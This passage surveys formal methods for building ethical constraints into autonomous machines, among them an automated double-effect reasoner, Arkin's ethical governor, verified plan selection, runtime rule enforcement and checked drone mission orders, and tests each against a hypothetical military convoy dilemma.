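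F1 and F3b require only that a proof is missing. The same group's 2006 method was far stricter, because it let a robot act only if it could prove the action permissible. If someone forgets to prohibit an action in V0's code, that action will pass F1.

The means test is the most original part. To test whether a harm is a means to a later benefit, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then tries to prove that the benefit no longer occurs. If the proof succeeds, the harm was a means. For example, if the man whom the bystander pushed is deleted, the trolley hits the others, so his death was a means. The death of the person on the side track was a side effect, because the trolley still leaves the main track when that person is deleted.

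Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called the definition "far from perfect" and noted that it becomes unintuitive when harm and benefit involve the same object. This matters for machines that carry casualties. If a robot hurts a wounded soldier's broken leg while dragging him to safety, deleting the soldier for the test also deletes his rescue. His pain then counts as a means to saving him, so F4 forbids the rescue.

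They also proposed a fifth condition, that the agent would prefer a different situation in which it did not have to act. They left it out of the program because it requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Later that year, in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) split the condition into a desire that the situation were different and a belief that in a different situation the agent would not perform the action. They also gave a rule for proving "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true." The program must find a part of its information that is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. Any such part will do, so the rule can support opposite conclusions. Suppose V0 is in the town and V1 is outside it. The program can prove that if they had been in the same place, V0 would have been outside, by keeping V1's position,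 or that V0 would still have been in the town, by keeping V0's.

### Triple effect

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for a third trolley case, in which the side track loops back towards the five. The diverted trolley will still reach them unless it hits the person on the loop. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving them, but most people still accept turning the switch. Kamm's doctrine allows an agent to rely on a harm as long as the agent does not intend it.

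Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that their version of double effect already includes triple effect and adds F4, the ban on harmful means. If so, dropping F4 should leave triple effect. But in their test, pushing a man in front of a trolley failed only F4, so without F4 their program would permit an act that hardly anyone accepts. The program derives intentions from duties, and the agent's only stated duty was to save the people on the main track. It therefore derived no intention to kill the man, although most people would say that someone who pushes him intends him to be hit.

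### The trolley simulations

The simulations used two people on the main track, since any number above one gives the same result. The trolley starts at position 0 on the main track, and the two people are at positions 4 and 5. In the first scenario, a switch at position 3 can send the trolley to a side track with one person on it. In the second, the agent can push one person onto the main track at position 3. Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and the margin γ is 0.5.

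| | Turning the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Permitted | Not permitted, because F4 fails |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios together took another 0.57 seconds. Read strictly, F2 would not count the lives that the switch saves, because nobody has died yet and so the action ends no death. The comparison presumably came from running each scenario with and without the action.

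One decision about the switch took between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds in total. In 2.2 seconds, a truck at 50 km/h travels about 30 metres, which is more than the gap between V0 and the truck ahead. A newer computer would be faster, but modelling a real street would take many more than 39 formulas. First-order logic is also undecidable, as is the higher-order logic that LogiKEy uses. The authors hoped to reduce this problem with a library of common proof patterns. It seems safer for a vehicle to run such proofs before departure.

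Both verdicts match those of most people in earlier experiments, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took that agreement as a reason to automate this doctrine rather than another. Their paper also cites an experiment by Malle and colleagues, in which people judged the choices in such a dilemma differently when a robot made them. Judgments about human bystanders may therefore not reliably predict what people would accept from an autonomous truck.

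### Building a new agent or checking an old one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed two ways to use the conditions. An engineer can build a new agent that reasons in the calculus and takes only actions that meet the conditions, or can add them to an existing system as a checking layer. The existing system may be a planner, a neural network or a mixture, as long as it discloses what it intends and what it treats as forbidden. A complete black box does not meet this requirement. Its makers could have it report its intentions in words, but the checker would then depend on those reports being true.

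They sketched how two common designs might qualify. A classical planner starts from an explicit goal, which can serve as its intention. It also lists what each step requires and changes, so a checker can look for harms that an early step of the plan relies on. The other design chooses actions under uncertainty to maximise a reward. It has no separate goal and treats each state of the world as a single unit, so engineers would have to add goals and divide its states into good and bad parts. Neither sketch was a working system. Eight years later, *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) still described combining ethical theories with learning systems as an open challenge.

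### Tracing the chain of causes

Two years before this work, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, automated the doctrine in answer set programming, in which people write rules and a solver computes every consistent set of conclusions, or answer set. They objected that in an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, the programmer labelled each killing as intentional or not, so the program only repeated the label. Their own program separates the facts of the case from the ethics and works out the causal links itself.

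Berreby and colleagues' model traces causes through a chain of events. An event causes the fluents (conditions that can change over time) that it starts, and a fluent that an event requires is one of that event's causes. Anything that causes one link in the chain also causes the links that follow from it. The switch puts the train on the side track, the train's position there lets it run on, and running on leads to the crash, so the switch is a cause of the crash. Berreby and colleagues rejected the simpler definition of a cause as something without which the result would not have happened, because it misses some causes. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a stone while Billy stands ready to throw his, Suzy causes the break even though the bottle would have broken anyway.

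Prevention needs separate rules because the program has to consider an event that never happened. An action prevents an event if it removes something the event needed, everything else the event needed was in place, and the event does not occur. The program therefore again has to compare what happened with what would have happened, but only for prevention.

Four rules then forbid harmful means. The relevant one rejects an action that causes one bad event which in turn prevents another. Pushing the onlooker causes a crash that kills him, and this crash prevents the crash into the five workmen, so the program rejects the push. Throwing the switch prevents the crash into the five directly, not through the death on the side track. The solver returned one answer set, which contained the switch. When there were more people on the side track than on the main one, the program rejected the switch too.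 The program had to choose exactly one of the two actions, so it could not do nothing.

The two programs give different results in a case closer to war. Suppose the man in the road is about to set off a bomb he is carrying, and V0 runs him over to stop him. The deletion test removes the bomb along with the man. The crews are safe without him, so his death counts as a side effect and F4 is satisfied. The program by Berreby and colleagues counts his death as a means, because it prevents the explosion, and forbids the action. Aquinas would probably have agreed with the first program, on grounds of self-defence. Under the law of war, a man carrying out an attack is a lawful target, so whether his death is a means would not decide the case.

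Berreby and colleagues equated intending a harm with using it as a means. The program therefore needs no theory of intention, but this also rules out triple effect, which depends on the difference between the two. They left a fuller treatment of intention for later. In *Embedded ethics*, other researchers have since applied a formal version of double effect to a drone's dilemma.

### The convoy case in numbers

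The numbers in this part are invented. Suppose that driving on avoids an ambush but kills the man with probability 0.9, and that stopping spares him but leads, with probability p, to an ambush that kills four soldiers. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the vehicle drives on and 4p if it stops. If every death counts equally, the net benefit of driving on is therefore 4p − 0.9, which is zero at p = 0.225.

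V0 easily meets most of the other conditions. The program infers that V0 intends the crews' safety because it has a duty to protect them, and infers no intention to kill the man because it has no duty to do so. If the man were absent, the truck would drive through an empty street and the crews would be just as safe, so his death is a side effect. Unless a rule forbids driving on, the verdict depends on p.

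The truck stops if one intelligence officer puts p, the probability of an ambush, at 0.2, but drives on if another puts it at 0.25. The logic can't determine which officer is right. Driving on is justified only if more than one in five men who step out in front of a convoy are starting an ambush that kills four soldiers. That seems far too high for most towns, but a commander who has just lost a crew may disagree.

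The 2017 program could not use these estimates because it had no way to handle uncertainty. Someone would have to tell it whether an ambush will follow. If they enter that one will, driving on saves a net three lives (four soldiers saved, one man killed) and passes. If they enter that none will, driving on kills a man and saves no one.

Another problem is that the margin γ can rule out both actions. With γ at 0.5, the value used in the trolley simulations, driving on passes only if p is above 0.35. Stopping also puts lives at risk, and if the program tests it against driving on, stopping passes only if p is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.35 neither action passes, and the truck falls back on whatever default its programmers chose.

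A third option, slowing down, changes the answer again. Suppose it cuts the chance of killing the man to 0.1 and, because the convoy keeps moving, halves the chance of the ambush. The expected number of deaths is then 0.1 + 2p.

| Chance that stopping leads to an ambush (p) | Stop | Slow down | Drive on | Fewest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.9 | Stop |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Slow down |
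| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Slow down |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Drive on |

Slowing down is now best for any p between 0.05 and 0.4, and driving on is best only above 0.4. At p = 0.3, driving on still beats stopping, so a program that compared only those two would kill the man more often than necessary. Conditions F1 to F4 apply to one action at a time and do not require the program to check for a less harmful one. The fifth condition comes closest to requiring this, since it was explained as meaning that the action is unavoidable. But it requires only a desire that things were different, which a truck could have without ever evaluating partial braking.

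Walzer's demand that soldiers accept some risk for the sake of civilians could be represented by giving soldiers' deaths less weight, though the doctrine does not specify this weight either. If a soldier's death counts half as much as the man's, the break-even point between stopping and driving on rises from 0.225 to 0.45.

The law of war provides a firmer basis, the presumption of civilian status, which requires the program to count the man's death in full. Without it, a program that thought him as likely to be an insurgent as not might count his death at half value, which would lower the break-even point to about 0.11. The presumption does not lower p, because gunmen may be waiting whether or not he is a civilian. It does affect F1, because if driving on amounts to an attack on him, the law forbids it whatever the value of p.

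The law also requires more than the doctrine of double effect does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the duty of precaution and a customary rule that armed forces must give effective warning of attacks where circumstances allow. It concludes that an attack can satisfy double effect, including proportionality, and still be wrong. These duties apply to V0 even at values of p where the doctrine would permit driving on.

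### Whether a truck can intend anything

The main objection is that the doctrine judges agents by their intentions and a truck has none. St Amant and colleagues held that a robot does not care about outcomes and that programming it to simulate caring would not change this. If they are right, no truck can satisfy the fifth condition, because a truck cannot prefer to be in a different situation.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not answer this directly. Their closest answer is an example with two self-driving cars, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can, so only the first complies with the doctrine. The cars may have the same options and assign the same values to outcomes, so a checker needs separate information about their intentions. It cannot infer intentions from values alone,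 because most people would value a million dollars but do not intend to win it. An intention here is roughly what a system is trying to bring about, so a planner has one as soon as somebody gives it a goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that how motivations turn into intentions was still an open question.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a later definition by Ward and colleagues that makes this thinner notion more precise and is based only on choices. An agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome certain anyway, the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer its course of action. If the crews were certain to be safe, V0 would have no reason to drive on, so it intends their safety. V0 would still drive on if the man were certain to die, so it does not intend his death. The definition also gives a sensible result for the man with the bomb.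 If he were certain to die before he could set it off, V0 could stop, so it does intend to kill him. The deletion test failed to detect this intention.

Some behavioural measures cannot make this distinction. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats an intention as the state of the world that an agent plans towards. Its proposed "intention quotient" compares how likely the agent made an outcome with the lowest and highest likelihoods it could have chosen. If driving on gives the highest chance of hitting the man, V0 gets the maximum score for hitting him, whether it aimed at him or merely failed to stop.

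Asking people whether a harm was intended would not settle the matter, because their answers depend partly on whether they approve of the act. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people would say he intended the death, but they would not say so of someone who did the same to save five lives.

Thomas Scanlon and other philosophers have argued that intentions matter to how well someone deliberated, not to whether the act was permissible. If that is correct, an army could drop F3 and lose little, since F3 did not stop the program from approving the push. The car that likes killing dogs does the right thing when it has to hit either a person or a dog and hits the dog, but it should still come off the road because it will go after dogs when no person is in danger.

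## Blocking forbidden actions while the machine runs

The double-effect program took more than two seconds to judge one trolley case, far too long for a check that a moving machine must repeat constantly. Designers who want machines to check their own actions while running have therefore mostly used simpler rules that a program can evaluate almost instantly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the first detailed military design of this kind with US Army funding.

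### The ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It checks only lethal actions, and either lets the command through or replaces it with a non-lethal one. Arkin named it after the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine to regulate its speed.

One part of the program turns sensor data, mission boundaries and outside intelligence into plain statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". Another part compares these statements with a list of constraints. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, stored with a logical condition, its legal source, a human-readable explanation and an on/off switch. The program keeps prohibitions from the law of war in long-term memory, and nobody can change them without two-key permission. It keeps the rules of engagement in short-term memory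 because they change from mission to mission.

The governor then works through four questions:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? Each mission has its own threshold.
2. Would the attack break any active prohibition? A single one is enough to block it.
3. Does at least one active obligation require the attack? If none does, the governor blocks it.
4. Is the expected harm to civilians proportionate?

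The third question makes the governor stricter than ordinary deontic logic, in which anything not forbidden is permitted. The governor blocks an attack that the rules allow but do not require.

For the fourth question, Arkin used Walzer's demand that soldiers actively try to reduce the harm they foresee. The program searches through ways of carrying out the attack, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the harm from the rest. It then checks a table showing which of four levels of collateral damage are permitted for a target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. The table permits no collateral damage for a target of importance 1 and any level for a target of importance 5. Arkin's group described these values as purely hypothetical. An army would have to write its own table, and a row like the one for importance 5 sets no limit on damage. The search begins with the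 most effective means of attack and tries a weaker one only if the harm is too great. It can therefore settle on a permitted attack when a less harmful one was available, which falls short of what Walzer asked.

When the governor blocks an attack, the robot resumes its mission. The governor reports which constraint caused the block, so the robot's planner or a human commander can look for an alternative. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor also signals friendly forces to take him prisoner.

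### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft ordered to attack enemy forces inside set zones. They programmed the aircraft to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to block.

In one demonstration, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because of a prohibition on attacks near cultural property, and reported the reason. In another, the aircraft found a small enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. An obligation to engage enemy convoys applied, so the governor found a way to attack that would spare both buildings. The attack might still have killed the people in the taxi, which the table allowed at that level of importance.

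The simulations showed that the program could apply its rules to the facts it received and identify the rule that decided the case. They did not test whether an aircraft could tell soldiers from mourners, because the simulator supplied the identification. Arkin called accurate identification a major assumption of the research. The simulations also did not establish whether the coded rules accurately represented the law or whether the estimates of harm would match the harm caused by real attacks.

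*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes simulating many variants of the convoy and taxi case to score how well a weapon system complies with the law. It is unclear whether any armed force has used the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback", although the Defense Department kept talking to him. He told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he believed the framework could also be used in personal-care robots, and that his group had already developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

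### Choosing the least bad plan

A governor that can only refuse actions is of little use in an emergency, when every action may do some damage. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore moved the check to before the machine commits to a plan. They treated ethical rules as concerns that the machine may violate if it has no better option.

Their program, written at the University of Liverpool, controls a civilian unmanned aircraft. It is a "belief, desire, intention" agent, which means that it stores information about the world, its goals and what it is currently doing to achieve them. Programmers give it a library of plans for normal flight, and the design assumes that these have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no suitable plan left or the plan it has tried isn't working. The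 agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the concerns it risks violating. The agent chooses among the plans using its own ranking of those concerns.

The ranking depends on the phase of flight. Moving ten metres to the left is usually harmless in the air but may injure someone on the ground.

In the main example, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. Another aircraft, with people aboard, is crossing the runway ahead. Lights line both edges, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The ranking runs from 1, the least serious violation, to 4, the most serious:

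| Route | What the aircraft risks | Ranks of the concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging itself; hitting the runway lights | 1 and 2 |
| Turn right | Damaging itself; hitting the staff member | 1 and 3 |
| Straight on | Hitting the manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares plans by their most serious violation. If they tie, it chooses the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it moves down to the next rank. Here it turns left, whereas a program that only counted violations would have gone straight on, because that route has one violation and the others have two.

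The agent may also break the law to prevent something worse. In a second scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on, and a breach of the Rules of the Air ranks as less serious than a collision. Dennis and colleagues wanted this because human pilots would also disregard the rules to save a life. Arkin's governor lacks this flexibility because its prohibitions from the law of war are absolute.

The method does not distinguish degrees of probability or harm. A small risk of brushing against the staff member counts as much as a certainty of killing him, and either would outweigh the loss of the aircraft and all the runway lights.

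### What the model checker proves

Testing the brake failure once shows only that the agent turned left once. A model checker examines every state the program can reach. With four concerns, each plan can have any of 16 sets of labels, so three plans can be labelled in 4,096 ways. A computer can easily check them all, though doing so by hand would be tedious.

The agent's language, Ethan, extends an older language, Gwendolen. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that Gwendolen's model checker examines the code the agent will actually run, so engineers do not have to trust a simplified copy. The checker runs in advance and does not slow the agent in operation. Engineers state the property they want in a logic with operators for time and belief.

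*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) summarises the central property for Ethan as the requirement that the agent violates a concern only if every other available plan is worse. Strictly, another plan may be equally bad, in which case the agent may take either. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) adds the qualification that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

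The proof therefore covers only the step from the agent's beliefs to its choice. If the staff member has walked over to the left side of the runway and the agent still believes he is on the right, it will turn left and hit him, and the proof will still be valid. The agent also concludes that all is well whenever it has no belief that the brakes have failed. If the brake sensor failed along with the brakes, the agent would continue with its normal take-off plan.

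The proof doesn't cover the planner's work either. Dennis and colleagues wrote the routes and labels for each scenario by hand because they did not build a general planner. An agent can't choose a route that the planner did not provide, such as one that ends harmlessly on the grass.

The proof also doesn't show that the ranking is right. The code printed for the brake failure numbers the concerns in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip, since the agent turned left and the code for the head-on scenario uses the same order as the text. But an agent that applied the paper's rule to those numbers would drive straight at the manned aircraft, and it could still be proved to have obeyed its ranking.

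The same approach works for other kinds of ethical checks. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, examined a governor that discards options after simulating their consequences. Deciding which properties should be proved is harder. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, pointed out that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argued that asking the people affected about their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

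### Rules that tell the machine what to do

By 2026, researchers were building checks that could order a robot to act as well as stop it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote such checks for an imagined care robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot guides their exercise, brings their meals and calls a nurse if something goes wrong.

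Its nine rules all begin "if this happens, do that", and seven of them add exceptions of the form "unless something else is true, in which case do another thing". One of these seven applies when a patient in a training session is not exercising:

- The robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages them,
- unless it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks on its screen what they would like to do,
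- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

A separate program, the enforcer, runs alongside the robot's own software. It turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention, evaluates the rules and converts the resulting duties into tasks. These tasks override whatever the robot had planned. Before use, tools check the rules for conflicts, such as duties to open and close the same door at the same moment. Operators can load new rules without stopping the robot.

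The team generated 750 random situations, and the enforcer produced the expected duty in all of them. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds on average, and communication and the surrounding software accounted for the rest. At 50 km/h, V0 would travel about a metre in 76 milliseconds. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still only about 15 milliseconds for artificial rulebooks about the size of the largest published one in the team's comparison, which has 39 rules.

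The perfect score is weak evidence that the rules are good, because the team derived the expected answers from the same rules the enforcer was running. The tests could reveal a programming error but not a bad rule. The exercise rule illustrates the difference. An "unless" clause takes effect only if all the conditions before it are also true. If a patient stops early because of pain and the robot has not yet encouraged them, it encourages them to go on. If a patient completes every repetition and is then in pain, the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and wrote that the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. Four experts on this kind of rule had reviewed the rules.

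The tests also used simulated perception, with a test program supplying the conditions. A small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot, and the enforcer ran on a separate workstation. The team then demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet handle time limits, which would matter a great deal on a road. Their design also requires the robot to be in a stable state before its behaviour changes. A care robot can usually reach one by standing still, but a truck mid-swerve may have to finish the swerve first.

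Checks on physical behaviour during operation can catch problems that a proof about decisions misses. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for capturing space debris. Its designers had written 20 requirements for it. Programs monitoring the arm detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. They also showed that hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

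Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that designers still decide too much in advance. They would keep law and safety as fixed limits and let a system negotiate everything else with the people it affects while it runs. Their example is an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance the quality of its data against privacy and disturbance to wildlife. They propose a research programme and have not yet built a working system. Arkin's division between permanent law and rules for each mission already goes a small way in this direction. However, a pedestrian with two seconds to cross in front of a truck has no time to negotiate with it.

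### When every option breaks a rule

A veto works best when doing nothing is safe. A robot that does not fire usually harms no civilian, although it may leave soldiers under attack without help. V0, however, has no neutral action. The governor as Arkin designed it would not examine the truck's driving, because it checks only attacks that the software proposes. If engineers extended it to cover driving, it might block both stopping and driving on. The armed robot resumes its mission after a veto, but if the truck did the same, it would run the man over.

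*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026), a proposal for building ethical rules into the training of AI, includes a reasoner that handles such deadlocks more openly. It ranks actions much as Ethan does, but adds strict rules that it may not trade against anything else. If an attacker asks where somebody is, for example, the reasoner prefers a lie, because protecting life ranks above telling the truth. It reports a tie when two actions violate the same rules, and a conflict when every action breaks a strict rule. A person may then decide, or the reasoner may fall back on some other goal. Drechsler and Plump demonstrated it only on small worked examples, and noted that its guarantees hold only relative to its model of the world.

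| Design | When every option breaks a rule | How inaction can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Blocks the attack; the robot resumes its mission | The robot fails to protect someone, or a vehicle simply keeps going |
| Ethical plan selection | Takes the least bad plan, or either of two that tie | The planner does not label the harm that waiting would cause |
| Run-time enforcement | Carries out the duty that the rules attach to the situation | No rule covers the situation, so the enforcer does not step in |
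| *Formal Raising* | Ranks the actions and reports the problem | The machine waits for a person to answer |

Ranking avoids paralysis but can give strange results in the convoy case. Suppose V0's most important rule is "do not endanger human life" and a much less important one is "keep moving". Driving on endangers the man and stopping endangers the crews, so each option violates the first rule once. The agent moves down to the next rule, which only stopping violates, and drives on. The much less important rule therefore determines whether the agent endangers the man, even if the chance of an ambush is one in a thousand, as long as the planner labels it as a risk.

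Engineers could fix this by splitting the first rule in two and ranking "do not run anyone over" above "do not expose the crews to attack". V0 would then stop, even if an ambush were certain to kill four soldiers, because the ranking counts broken rules, not how many people die.

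## Writing ethical limits into mission orders

A program like Ethan makes its own choice when every option breaks a rule. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School would rather have an officer make that choice before the machine leaves. The officer's orders state what the robot must do, which limits it must respect, and what to do if it is about to break one. Software checks the orders before launch.

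Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) described the approach in full in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*. Raytheon, an arms manufacturer, paid for the work, and Wu was one of its engineers. The three argued that AI systems have no capacity for morality and that only professional soldiers and sailors have the authority to direct lethal force. The robot therefore contains no formal ethical reasoner, and planners use logic earlier to check the orders. The project's home page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, applies the same principle to "lifesaving force", the group's term for sending a robot to help someone.

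### Why the group dropped theorem proving

The group had started with a theorem prover on board. Phoenix, a robot submarine about 1.8 metres long that went to sea in the mid-1990s, carried a separate computer running Prolog, a programming language that answers questions by searching for proofs. Prolog took the place of the submarine's commander. At the start of each mission, it searched for a way to carry out the mission given the rules, facts and goals, and Phoenix then acted on the answer.

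Phoenix performed well at sea, but nobody could prove in advance that it always would. Its rules used predicate (first-order) logic, which is undecidable. An undetected contradiction in the rules could also have made the vehicle's behaviour unpredictable, much as V0's collision did in standard deontic logic.

Aries, a larger submarine, replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s. Each of its missions was a finite-state machine, here meaning a fixed list of phases with a fixed next phase for each possible result. The researchers could follow every path through the list and confirm that it did what they intended. According to Brutzman and colleagues, this simpler logic was enough for every task they expected to give an autonomous vehicle.

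The proof covered only the sequence of phases. "Search this area" counted as a single step, whatever happened during the search, and Aries could do only what someone had listed. Neither submarine carried any ethical constraints. The group decided to add them in the early 2010s, when it was considering experiments with larger and more powerful robots.

### Three layers and three results

The robot's software has three layers, modelled on a submarine's crew. The execution layer, like the junior sailors, carries out commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees". The tactical layer, like the watch officers, combines these commands into tasks, such as searching an area. The strategic layer, like the captain, decides which task comes next, and most ethical limits belong in this layer. In V0, the execution layer would work the brakes, the tactical layer would follow the truck ahead, and the strategic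 layer would hold the convoy's orders.

The strategic layer starts a task and waits for one of three results, which is why the group calls the scheme tri-state logic:

- **Success:** the robot has done what the phase required.
- **Failure:** the robot cannot complete the phase. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, reserved this for final failures. An engine that doesn't start at the first attempt leaves the phase still under way.
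- **Exception:** the robot recognises that carrying on would break a constraint.

Mathematically, a mission is a function δ that takes a phase and a result and gives the next phase, for example δ(search, success) = track. With three possible results, *n* working phases have 3*n* entries, few enough for an officer to read. A rescue drone that can't find anyone needs different instructions from one that is about to get in a helicopter's way, and having a separate result for the second case prompts planners to think about it in every phase. Two results would be enough in principle, because planners can build a three-way choice out of two two-way ones.

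A robot must be constantly aware of its surroundings to recognise an exception. Brutzman and colleagues thought such awareness might also have prevented some recent deaths in airliners and self-driving cars. Their diagrams also use the exception result for unexpected problems and unplanned failures, so a robot whose log ends in an exception was not necessarily about to break an ethical limit.

### From an order to a checked mission

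Planners first divide the mission into phases and draw the branches between them. They then write it in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured text format. A search order, for example, can specify the area, the range of depths and the required probability of finding the target, while the tactical layer chooses the route. Software can translate the same order into the programming languages of different robots.

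The vocabulary does not always fit the task. In the group's diagrams, the step in which a robot tells friend from foe has the type "SAMPLE", a term for taking environmental samples. Brutzman and colleagues conceded that this wording was awkward for scanning vessels.

Next, software converts the order into statements in the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in some field and the relations they can have. A line in the Naval Postgraduate School's rescue mission, for instance, states that Goal1 "hasNextOnSuccess" Goal2. A program then looks for contradictions and gaps. A mission must start with exactly one goal, and the robot must be able to reach every other goal from there. The most useful rule matches the mission to the vehicle:

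> Vehicle V can perform mission M only if V can execute every goal in M and can identify every constraint on M.

To "identify" a constraint means to recognise that a breach is imminent. If V0's orders included the constraint "do not hit a civilian", this rule would keep the truck at the depot until someone could state that its sensors recognise civilians. Somebody types that statement in, and the program cannot test whether it is true. The rule is therefore a real safeguard only if the person is honest, since no honest engineer could state that the sensors can tell whether a man whose intentions are unclear is a civilian.

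The ontology language, OWL, also caused problems. It comes from the World Wide Web, where no page contains everything, so it treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. If planners forget to name a mission's first goal, reasoning software may infer that an unnamed one exists. If they name two first goals, it may infer that both names refer to the same goal. A checker for military orders should report both as errors. In 2022, Brutzman and colleagues were exploring SHACL, a language for checking data, as a way around these problems.

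After the ontology check, planners run the mission in a simulator called the AUV Workbench, which includes a physical model of the vehicle, and revise the orders if something goes wrong. An officer must then approve the orders. As a test, Brutzman and colleagues proposed asking the officer whether their own team could carry out the mission without the robot. If the officer can't follow the order, it needs more work. They also wanted each order digitally signed, so that a commander could not later deny having given it and an enemy who captured a robot could not pass off an order as the commander's.

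### A sailor overboard

In the group's most developed example, a drone helps find a sailor who has fallen off a ship. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) divides the mission into eight phases, and the last three are ways for it to end. The table gives the number of the phase that follows each result. Entries marked "logged" appear in runs that the Naval Postgraduate School recorded. The others are inferences from the phase descriptions, so the group's program may differ.

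| Phase | What the drone does | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deploy | Launches at once | 2 (logged) | 7 | 8 |
| 2. Rendezvous | Goes straight to the best known position | 4 | 3 (logged) | 8 |
| 3. Search | Looks for the sailor and marks the position | 4 | 8 (logged) | 8 (logged) |
| 4. Track | Stays with the sailor, out of the rescuers' way | 5 | 3 or 8 | 5 or 8 |
| 5. Proceed to recovery | Goes to where the ship can pick it up | 6 | 7 | 8 |
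| 6. Final success | Halts and prepares for pickup | – | – | – |
| 7. Final failure | Halts and switches on a recovery beacon | – | – | – |
| 8. Final exception | Halts and awaits further orders | – | – | – |

Suppose the drone launches, reaches the reported position and finds nobody there. It searches, finds the sailor and stays close until rescuers have him. Then it goes to be picked up. The ship remains near enough for an operator to order the drone away or take manual control if it gets in the way.

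Five working phases with three results each give 15 branches. If no phase repeats, the drone can take at most 3⁵ = 243 paths, few enough for a person to check by hand. The actual number is far lower because many runs end early.

Checking them by hand also shows a questionable choice in the logged runs, where the drone halts and awaits orders both when its search fails and when the search hits an exception. A drone that has found nobody should probably keep looking elsewhere while its battery lasts, while one about to cross a helicopter's path should move away. The third result was meant to separate such cases, but here the planners gave both the same next step.

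The plan also assumes that only one person is in the water. If the drone sees a second sailor while tracking the first, its current task has neither succeeded nor failed, and no constraint is about to be broken unless someone wrote one for this case. The drone therefore keeps tracking the first sailor, whereas a human lookout would raise the alarm about the second.

### A lifeboat, pirates and a false warship

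Three further missions add distance, weapons and deception.

In the lifeboat mission, a robot finds and follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon, where it may lose contact with the ship whose captain has a legal duty to help. It therefore needs advance instructions for lost communications and low fuel. If fuel runs low, one option is to stay with the survivors, by landing on the boat, attaching itself or drifting nearby, and run its beacon while power remains. Brutzman and colleagues found that a mission phase could have several constraints, but that combining them took careful thought.

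In the **pirate mission**, an armed robot protects a merchant ship from a gang in small boats. It classifies every vessel as friend, foe, neutral or unknown and photographs those nearby. A human must confirm the classification before the robot may use lethal force. The robot then warns the pirates by loudspeaker, lights, siren, smoke and radio, and watches how they respond. A commander can order a warning shot. If the attack continues and the commander has authorised lethal force, the robot shoots to disable or kill, and keeps checking whether the pirates have retreated. When ammunition runs low, it either keeps some in reserve or continues fighting without holding any back.

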